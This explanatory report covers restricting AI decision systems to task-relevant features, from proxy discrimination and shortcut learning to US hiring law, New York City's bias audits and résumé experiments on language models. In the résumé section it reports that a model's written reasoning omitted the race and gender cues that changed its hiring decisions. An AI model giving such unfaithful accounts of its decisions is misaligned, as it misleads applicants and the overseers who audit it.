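# Limiting AI systems to task-relevant features and means

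## What it means to limit an AI to relevant features

A task-relevance constraint requires a system that decides or acts for some purpose to use only information that bears on that purpose, even where other information would improve its results. People have long placed such requirements on one another. A teacher marking an exam should ignore the pupil's surname, and a lender should ignore the applicant's religion, even if those details might help predict the outcome. With an AI system, the two difficulties are defining what "bears on the purpose" means for a program whose rules nobody wrote by hand, and finding out whether the program complies.

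The AI systems discussed here are learned models. To build one, a developer picks a target, which is the quantity the decision should track, such as job performance or loan repayment, and gathers past cases in which the target is known. Each case includes inputs, the data the model receives, such as an income or a postcode. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the recorded targets as closely as possible. The model may also learn to respond to properties that were not among its inputs. Here, "feature" means any property a model responds to, whether it was given as an input or inferred from the inputs.

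An AI system can sometimes infer a feature that is missing from its inputs. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested language models on names from Florida and North Carolina voter files, where voters had reported their own race. The best accuracy from names was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for a standard statistical method that combines surname with place of residence. If a field marked "ethnicity" were deleted from such a model's inputs, the model could still infer ethnicity from names.

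### How a model comes to use whatever predicts

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, contrasts two ways of making a decision rule. In the older way, a committee debates which criteria matter and how much weight each deserves. In "predictive optimization", people mostly debate the target, and a model learns the weights from data. The chapter gives the example of a coach picking a track team. If the only shoe supplier sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster, then sneaker colour reliably predicts speed without affecting it. A model trained on these runners would tend to use colour, because training favours features that reduce prediction error, whether or not they are good reasons for picking a runner.

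Real models do much the same. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that models have exploited features such as image textures, background artefacts and rare words in text, and sometimes gender or race. Average accuracy can look fine while accuracy for particular subgroups is very poor.

Simple features also seem to have an advantage in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small two-layer network. The true rule is exclusive-or, meaning the answer depends on whether two binary values differ, so neither value helps on its own. The data also contain a simpler feature that is only accidentally correlated with the right answer. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, the simpler feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it. This always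 happens when the accidental correlation is as strong as possible.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines it by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but it carries none once the model is in use. The model's owner will want to fix this fault anyway, because it makes the model perform badly. Task-relevance constraints also rule out irrelevant features that keep predicting the target. For example, the sneaker rule works as long as the supplier keeps the same stock, but many people would still object to it.

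### Three senses of relevance

People who object that a feature is irrelevant might do so on different grounds. A feature is predictively relevant if it helps predict the target, and causally relevant if it is one of the target's causes. It is normatively relevant if it is an acceptable basis for the decision, given the decision's purpose.

A postcode can predict an outcome without being a cause of it or a proper basis for a decision, but in some tasks it is all three. In flood insurance, it predicts claims because where a house stands is part of why it floods, and few people would call it an improper basis for a premium. In university admissions, it may predict grades quite well, but largely because it stands in for schools and family income, and an admissions office would have trouble defending rejections based on address.

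A feature can be an unacceptable basis for a decision even if it causes the outcome being predicted. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, many US states limit how much car insurers can consider events such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereavement may well be a cause of claims, since it can lead to money troubles that make someone more likely to file one after a minor accident. But the laws restrict its use because it is outside the person's control. The chapter also describes the opposite case, in which housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents. This doesn't predict who needs housing most, but it may be a defensible judgement about who deserves help.

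Some engineers have wanted to make relevance in the causal sense a strict requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) adapts ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, to learned components, and adds a requirement for an analysis showing that every feature is causally related to the component's output. Under this requirement, a pedestrian detector may not use an image's average pixel value, however strongly it correlates with pedestrians in the data. Any feature a model uses affects its output, so the requirement presumably means that features must be causally related to the thing being detected. In vision, that thing usually causes the features, as when a pedestrian produces a leg-shaped patch in the image, so a rule that allowed only causes of the target would leave the detector with almost no features to use.

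Limiting a model to relevant features doesn't help if it is trained to predict the wrong target. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) discusses models meant to predict reoffending, which developers often train on re-arrests. Arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. A feature that tracks where police patrol could therefore be highly relevant to re-arrest but have little to do with reoffending.

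### A postcode and a deleted label

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, split equally between groups A and B. In group A, 10% will default, compared with 20% in group B. The applicants live in two postcodes, with 90% of group A in one and 90% of group B in the other. Within each group, postcode makes no difference to default. The law forbids the lender to use group membership, so the lender deletes the group label and trains a model on postcode alone.

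| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 applicants, 45 defaults | 50 applicants, 5 defaults |
| Group B | 50 applicants, 10 defaults | 450 applicants, 90 defaults |
| Model's prediction | 55 of 500, or 11% | 95 of 500, or 19% |

The average prediction for group A is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 19, which is 11.8%. For group B it is 18.2%. The groups' predictions would differ by 10 points if the model had the label, and they still differ by 6.4 points without it. If a share *q* of each group lives in its own postcode, the remaining gap is 10 × (2*q* − 1)² points, which is 0 when *q* is 0.5 and 9.6 when *q* is 0.99. A model with many inputs can often reconstruct group membership better than one postcode allows, which has the same effect as raising *q*. The 50 members of group A in postcode 2 fare worst, because they get a prediction of 19% although they default at 10%.

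Postcode is a proxy here, a feature that carries much of the information in another, usually barred, feature. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) defined proxy discrimination more narrowly, as the use of a neutral trait that disproportionately harms a protected class and is useful because it correlates with the prohibited characteristic. The postcode example fits this definition too. Prince's examples include shopping at a men's clothing store, which could predict car insurance claims because it correlates with gender. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expected the problem to grow as AI became smarter and data sets bigger. Unlike the postcode in this example, real postcodes usually carry some information of their own.

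### Forms a rule can take

The easiest rule to write is a list of forbidden or approved inputs, which anyone with access to the data feed can check. But the lender above already complies with a list that forbids the group label, and only a list that also excluded postcode would change its predictions. Prince and Schwarcz include the stricter version, a ban on every ground that regulators have not approved, among their possible reforms.

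A rule can instead require proof of a link to the target, as American hiring law does with its job-relatedness standard for selection tests. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that such a rule is ambiguous, which matters for learned models. It could require a link only for the model as a whole, in which case statistical accuracy on a sensible target is enough, or for each feature, in which case an accurate model full of odd inputs fails. The lender's postcode model passes under the first reading, but under the second it passes only if a correlation counts as a link.

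Other rules require the decision maker to give reasons. US lenders must already give applicants their reasons for refusing credit. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) proposed a more demanding duty in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. A firm would explain in advance why its data are an acceptable basis for an inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and methods are statistically reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences. The proposal covers normative and predictive relevance but does not separately require causation. Its value depends on faithfulness, meaning how closely a stated reason matches what drove the model's output.

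The strictest rules limit the causal routes by which a feature can affect a decision. Such a rule might let an address raise a flood premium because of a nearby river, but not because of who lives there. Prince and Schwarcz suggest a related statistical approach, using models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables. In the lending example, postcode adds nothing once group is held fixed, so such a model would give all 1,000 applicants the same 15%. The idea also applies to AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. A rule might let an agent raise a user's satisfaction by doing the work well, but not by changing what the user believes about the work.

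### Kinds of evidence

A rule also needs a way to catch violations, and the most familiar evidence is a comparison of outcomes by group. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, which need not be. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) illustrates disparate treatment with an employer who hires a man out of dislike for having women in the workplace. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025). If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it turns away 450 members of group B and 50 of group A without seeing a group label.

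The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues for using outcome evidence because many models are trade secrets or too complex to inspect. Federal policy has moved away from relying on such evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* (2025) reports that an April 2025 executive order aimed to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

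Similar outcomes across groups are a poor guide to whether a tool uses relevant features. A tool that scored candidates at random would show no systematic gap between groups, even though it used no relevant features. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) complains that vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let independent auditors test whether the products predict job performance.

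Counterfactual tests come closer. The tester changes one feature of a case, holds the rest fixed and sees whether the decision changes. Narayanan cites a 2021 investigation of Retorio, a tool that assesses people from video. The same video scored much higher after a digital edit added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Since nothing about the candidate had changed, this is strong evidence that an irrelevant feature affected the score. But these tests only cover features that the tester thinks to change. In the lending example, the obvious test is to switch the applicant's group, but this changes nothing because the model never receives the group. Switching the postcode moves the prediction from 11% to 19% but doesn't show why postcode matters.

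The remaining option is to inspect the model itself. A well-known method, LIME, estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a given prediction. The paper that introduced LIME applied it to a model that told wolves from huskies and found that the model relied mainly on snow in the background. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using LIME for car software, with an expert judging whether the important features are relevant. Snow is easy to recognise, but *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) warns that models may use features people cannot notice. It adds that saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, can fail basic checks or shift under small changes. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in vision models were spread through the whole network, so there is not always one place to look. Shallow layers mostly encoded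 the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly lost the core one.

### Defensible grounds and lost accuracy

The main reason to require relevance is that institutions with power over people's jobs and loans owe them decisions made on defensible grounds. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats this as a matter of respect. Private firms are often legally free to make bad decisions, but hardly anyone would accept an employer who hired by coin toss, even if applicants could apply elsewhere.

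The public seems to hold a similar view. In *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use various kinds of personal data. Respondents drew strong moral distinctions among the kinds of data, even after learning that the data predicted claims or defaults. Kiviat found that in their written answers, respondents asked whether the data was logically connected to the outcome and whether the companies' categories grouped morally different people together.

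However, excluding a predictive feature makes the lender's decisions less accurate. If the lender above has money for 500 loans and lends only in postcode 1, it can expect 55 defaults. If it isn't allowed to use postcode and picks 500 applicants at random, it can expect 75. Somebody pays for the 20 additional defaults, perhaps the borrowers who repay, through higher interest.

"Relevant" may also mean only "familiar". Selbst and Barocas discuss a model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Doctors could see what had gone wrong: asthma patients watched their breathing, reached hospital sooner and got faster treatment. If the model had linked skin cancer to lower risk instead, doctors would not have known whether to discard the pattern or learn from it. Requiring features to be causal doesn't solve this problem, because real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

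An explanation can also seem intuitive when it is wrong. While writing about the wolves and huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed over which animal had been in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have sounded equally convincing the other way round. They recommend that developers document how they built a model, including the options they considered and rejected, so that a reviewer can judge a strange feature by more than whether its explanation sounds convincing.

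## Job-relatedness in United States hiring law and New York City's bias audits

American courts have required some hiring tests to be relevant to the job since 1971, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Until 1965, the company's power station in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the employment part of the Civil Rights Act (Title VII) took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside Labor to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. It later let existing workers without a diploma transfer to better departments if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all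 graduates would have failed.

These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

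The Supreme Court did not dispute the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had no intent to discriminate, but it held that good intent was no defence. An employer whose requirement excluded a group had to show that the requirement had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question", and Duke Power could not. A vice-president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve its workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule were performing well and winning promotions. The Court concluded that a test has to assess whether a candidate suits the particular job, not how able the candidate is in general.

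An employer has to show that a test is relevant to the job only after the test is shown to exclude a group disproportionately. Congress wrote this structure into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch, sets out the three steps. The person suing must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

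It is unclear whether the "particular practice" in a learned model is the whole model or a single feature. The 1991 statute lets a plaintiff treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, which may well be true of most learned models.

### The 1978 Guidelines

In 1978, four federal agencies turned *Griggs* into a procedure in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. An employer first calculates the selection rate for each race, sex and ethnic group, the share of that group's applicants who are selected. Under the four-fifths rule, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The census figures in *Griggs* give a ratio of 12/34, or 0.35, for the diploma requirement, and the EEOC's figures give 6/58,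 or 0.10, for the tests.

The threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. The agencies first look at the result of the whole hiring process. If that shows no adverse impact, they do not usually examine the separate components, so they would normally miss an irrelevant test among them.

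If a hiring process has an adverse impact, the employer must validate the components that cause it. The Guidelines allow three kinds of validation study. For example, a company might hire call-centre staff using a model that scores applicants out of 100 based on their résumés.

A criterion-related study would test whether the scores predict performance. The company would compare the scores of a representative group of workers with a measure of their performance, such as error rate or the number of calls resolved. A correlation generally suffices if it is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong no more than one time in twenty. Managers who rate the workers must not let the scores influence their ratings, since the model would then be predicting its own effect. The study is much like testing a learned model on cases held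 back from training. The main difficulty is that the company observes performance only for the people it hired, and it probably hired few with low scores.

Content validation requires the test to be a representative sample of the job. A model that graded applicants on a simulated customer call might qualify. The résumé model mostly would not, because it infers ability from a document instead of observing any work. The Guidelines rule out content validation for tests that are said to measure traits such as intelligence, personality or leadership, as many AI hiring tools are. They allow an employer to count past experience if the specific behaviours in the old job resemble those in the new one. This could justify the résumé model's credit for earlier call-centre work, but not any credit for the applicant's choice of font.

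The third kind, construct validation, concerns a trait thought to underlie good performance. If the vendor says the résumé score measures patience, it must define patience, show that the score tracks it, and show with performance data that patient people do important parts of the job better. Showing that the score tracks the trait is especially hard for a learned model. The vendor of the video tool whose scores rose when someone edited a bookshelf into the background would have trouble showing this, since a bookshelf doesn't change the candidate's personality. The Guidelines describe construct validation as "extensive and arduous" and say it should include criterion-related studies.

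A vendor's reputation, sales material and client testimonials do not count as evidence of validity under any of the three. An employer may use a vendor's study, but only if the workers in that study did substantially the same major tasks as the employer's own workers. This matters for AI tools because one vendor may sell the same model for hundreds of different jobs.

### Odd features and biased ratings

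Criterion validation is the easiest of the three for a learned model to pass, and it restricts features the least. If a résumé model favours applicants who use a certain font, and those applicants later get better performance ratings, the font helps the model pass. Under the documentation rules in the Guidelines, an employer that weights different parts of a procedure must report the weights and the validity of the weighted total, but the relevant standard does not require a reason why each part should matter. In the terms used earlier, criterion validation establishes the predictive relevance of the score as a whole.

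A very weak correlation can also be statistically significant if the study is large enough. With 100 workers, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant at the 0.05 level. With 10,000 workers, 0.02 is enough, though a feature with that correlation accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they subject a procedure to "close review" if it has a low correlation, a large study behind it and a large adverse impact.

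The Guidelines also address a problem that has become much bigger with machine learning. If a company tests 200 unrelated features against performance in one sample, about ten will look significant by chance. The Guidelines warn against this "capitalization on chance" and give as an example the use of statistically optimal weights computed from a single sample, which fairly describes training a model. Their remedies are large samples and cross-validation, in which the employer checks the weights on people whose data wasn't used to set them. Cross-validation removes accidental patterns, but not irrelevant features that keep predicting performance, like the sneaker colours on the track team.

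Biased ratings are harder to deal with. Suppose two groups of equal size perform equally well, but supervisors mark one group down by half a standard deviation of true performance. Group membership then correlates at about 0.24 with the ratings, but not at all with performance. In a study of 100 workers, the correlation with ratings would be statistically significant more often than not. A postcode that predicts group membership as well as the one in the lending example would correlate at 0.19 with the ratings. A model trained on these ratings would learn to use the postcode, and doing so would make it look more accurate in a validation study that relied on the same ratings.

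One reply is that the Guidelines already require employers to address bias in the performance measure. Employers must design rating methods carefully, examine every measure for factors that unfairly alter a group's scores, and document what they did. They may also use production or error rates, which leave less room for a supervisor's opinion, though these can mislead if supervisors give some workers easier customers.

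The Guidelines also call for a fairness study, where feasible, to check whether members of a group perform better on the job than their test scores suggest. This study too needs a measure of performance, which in the example above would be the biased ratings. The group with lower scores would have lower ratings as well, so the study would find no unfairness. It could detect unfairness only if the test scores put the group at a greater disadvantage than the supervisors' ratings did.

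The search for alternatives offers more protection. Under the Guidelines, an employer choosing between two procedures that are about equally valid should use the one with less adverse impact. An employer could remove the postcode, retrain the model and measure how much validity it loses. If the loss is very small, the employer should drop the postcode, whether or not anyone can say why it was predictive. If the ratings are badly biased, however, removing the postcode will seem to make the model worse, because the model will no longer reproduce the bias.

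A more basic reply is that an employer has good reason to want whatever predicts performance, even if nobody can explain why it does. This seems right where the performance measure is sound and the prediction is strong. It still doesn't help the applicant rejected for using the wrong font, a reason few people would defend. Content validation comes much closer to protecting this applicant, but hardly any résumé-scoring model could satisfy it.

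### New York City's impact ratios

New York City adopted the first half of this procedure, the comparison of selection rates, but not the second. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which "job qualifications and characteristics" the tool will assess. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

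The city's rules considerably narrow the law, applying it to a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law doesn't apply to an employer that gives equal weight to a model's score, an interview and a reference, as long as the score doesn't overrule the rest.

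For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor makes separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The rules include a made-up audit of a résumé screener as an example. Five of the audit's fourteen combined groups are below.

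| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last group's ratio is below four-fifths, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. The auditor could also leave this group out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer may keep using the tool whatever the ratios are. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to Local Law 144, points out that the law requires employers to report disparities but sets no limit on them.

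The required calculation does not take into account the tool's features or its validity. Suppose 400 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for work as welders. One tool selects everyone born in an even-numbered month, which in this example is half of each group. Another selects everyone who passes a practical welding test, and more people in group A have had the chance to train.

| Tool | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
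|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Welding test | 240 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 0.67 |

The birth-month tool passes the four-fifths rule, but the welding test fails it. The employer could raise the welding test's ratio by making the test less relevant to the job. If it replaced the test with a coin toss for 180 applicants in each group, it could expect to select 222 people from group A and 178 from group B. The ratio would rise to 0.80, but the employer would hire many people who can't weld.

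Under the Guidelines, the welding test's low ratio would lead to a second stage, where the employer could defend the test with a content study. The birth-month tool would not reach that stage because the Guidelines require validation only where there is adverse impact. Where there is none, they only encourage employers to use valid procedures.

The city's measure has another weakness for tools that give scores. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If half of each group does, the ratio is 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth could still interview nobody from one group.

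The notice to candidates is the closest the law comes to a check on features, because it must name the characteristics that the tool uses. But the required audit does not include checking the notice against the model. A vendor could write "communication skills" in good faith about a model whose scores depend mainly on résumé length. Testing the claim would take access that auditors often lack. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. But according to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. Outsiders can still probe a tool by submitting résumés that differ in only one detail, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

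Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the law's requirements as a minimum set of bias tests. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. They write that other cities should reconsider, among other things, the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself before copying New York.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

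For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3% of the sample. These rates are low for a city where many large employers probably use automated hiring tools, but the searches could not show how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might use no tool, be unaware of the law, or have decided that its tool fell outside the law's definition. It might also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The study's title refers to this situation, in which an outsider can confirm compliance but not a violation.

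Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with bad results may not have published them. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since a published disparity could help someone sue them under federal law. *Null Compliance* puts the most an employer could owe the city at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

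The city has found few violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

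The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. The students could not classify these employers either. The department has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more audits but would not change which ratios they contain.

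### The federal position in late 2026

The federal government has meanwhile turned against the Guidelines. The executive order of April 2025 was an early step, and federal regulators have moved in a similar direction on credit. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the Guidelines unconstitutional. The office mainly argues that nearly every hiring criterion has a disparate impact on some group, so a strict standard pushes employers to adjust their decisions by race to avoid being sued. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, that threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it.

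The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent. Selection procedures would be "presumptively job-related", and an employer could be liable only for an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job. The Office also argues that documentation requirements discourage employers from trying new methods. It counts 34 essential items for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

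Validation costs are a fair complaint, especially for small firms, but the presumption would remove much of what *Griggs* required. The Office's opinion lists aptitude tests and high school graduation as presumptively job-related, yet Duke Power lost because it had required tests and a diploma without evidence that they were related to job performance. The Office answers that the facts in *Griggs* carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests. But the Court based its decision on the missing link to job performance, not on intent.

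An employer using a learned model would find the new standard very easy to meet, because almost any model trained on something called "performance" has a plausible connection to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older standard for this reason. Burrows argues that the question to ask of any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?", and that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

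The opinion has not changed the statute, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. It binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules on 31 July 2026. It still requires federal agencies to use job-related selection procedures, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) explains, but its rules no longer refer to the Guidelines for how to prove that a procedure is job-related.

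Another federal proposal could affect New York's audits. On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting the annual workforce reports that large employers have filed since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from that form, so the city may have to write its own list if the form disappears. States are also adding their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

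The best-known lawsuit over an AI hiring tool, *Mobley v. Workday*, depends less on the Guidelines than one might expect. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications, and says he was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

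In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. Vendor liability matters for evidence about relevance because the vendor is the party that knows how the model works, while Local Law 144 places its duties on employers. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither order decided whether the tools disadvantage older applicants or which features they use.

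Age falls outside most of the rules described above. The Guidelines exclude it, New York's impact ratios cover only race, ethnicity and sex, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims alone. Age claims are also easier to defend against, because since the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Smith v. City of Jackson*, an employer facing a disparate-impact claim over age has had to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, rather than business necessity.

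## Résumé experiments that test what language models respond to

An employer in New York can publish a bias audit even if no one has checked which details of a résumé affect its score. The most direct way to check is a counterfactual test, which uses two résumés that differ in one detail. Researchers have run millions of these tests on large language models, which are general-purpose text systems, such as GPT and Gemini, that some employers use to screen applicants.

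### Matched pairs

The design comes from field experiments on employers, which economists call correspondence studies. The experimenter answers real job adverts with fictitious applications, gives the applicants names that suggest different races or genders, and counts the replies. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, in which large US employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact Black applicants, though the gap varied widely among employers.

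Because the experimenter chooses the name on each résumé, differences in training or experience cannot explain a gap in replies, as they can when an auditor compares the selection rates of real applicants. An employer who received the same résumé under two names might notice, so field experimenters usually vary other details too and compare averages. Language models allow a tighter comparison, because a model can evaluate the two versions in separate sessions, without memory of the first, and the researcher can see whether a particular decision changes.

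A single flip proves little, because models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. But if an edit produces many more flips in one direction than in the other, the edit is changing decisions. The experiment doesn't show why, because a name can suggest social class as well as race, and the pair of résumés looks the same whichever of these the model responded to.

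### Bias that returns in realistic prompts

Early tests of this kind suggested that instructing a model not to discriminate was enough to remove most racial and gender gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like real hiring. They took real résumés from IT workers, varied the names, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

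In the simple version, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points.

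Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Phrases on Meta's careers page such as "people from all backgrounds" might have explained this direction, so Karvonen and Marks reran the test without the diversity language, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the résumés were anonymous except for one line about a college alumni network. Some candidates belonged to the Howard or Morehouse network, and others to the Georgetown or Emory network. The first two colleges are historically Black and the other two are mostly white, but both pairs are in the same two cities and have broadly similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can indicate things about a person other than race, but the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal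 representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates, and changing the name reversed its decision on 63 résumés. None of its explanations for those résumés mentioned race or gender. The prompts were simpler than real screening because they mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and nobody knows whether adding them would shrink or widen the gaps.

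### Weighing every part of a profile

Most audits change names because race and gender are the features people worry about. But a relevance constraint covers every feature, including those no law mentions. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) took this broader approach with profiles of freelance software developers. The researchers work at Malt, a freelance marketplace, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because the marketplace they studied was using it.

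The researchers listed a few realistic values for each part of a profile, such as one, five or nine years of experience, and built every combination, which is called a full factorial design. This gave 10,800 profiles, which they paired with 16 project descriptions to make 172,800 cases. Gemini scored each case three times on a 10-point scale. For any attribute, such as name or years of experience, every profile can be compared with others that differ only in that attribute. The average difference in their scores is the weight the model gives to it.

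| Change from a strong reference profile | Effect on score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No completed projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
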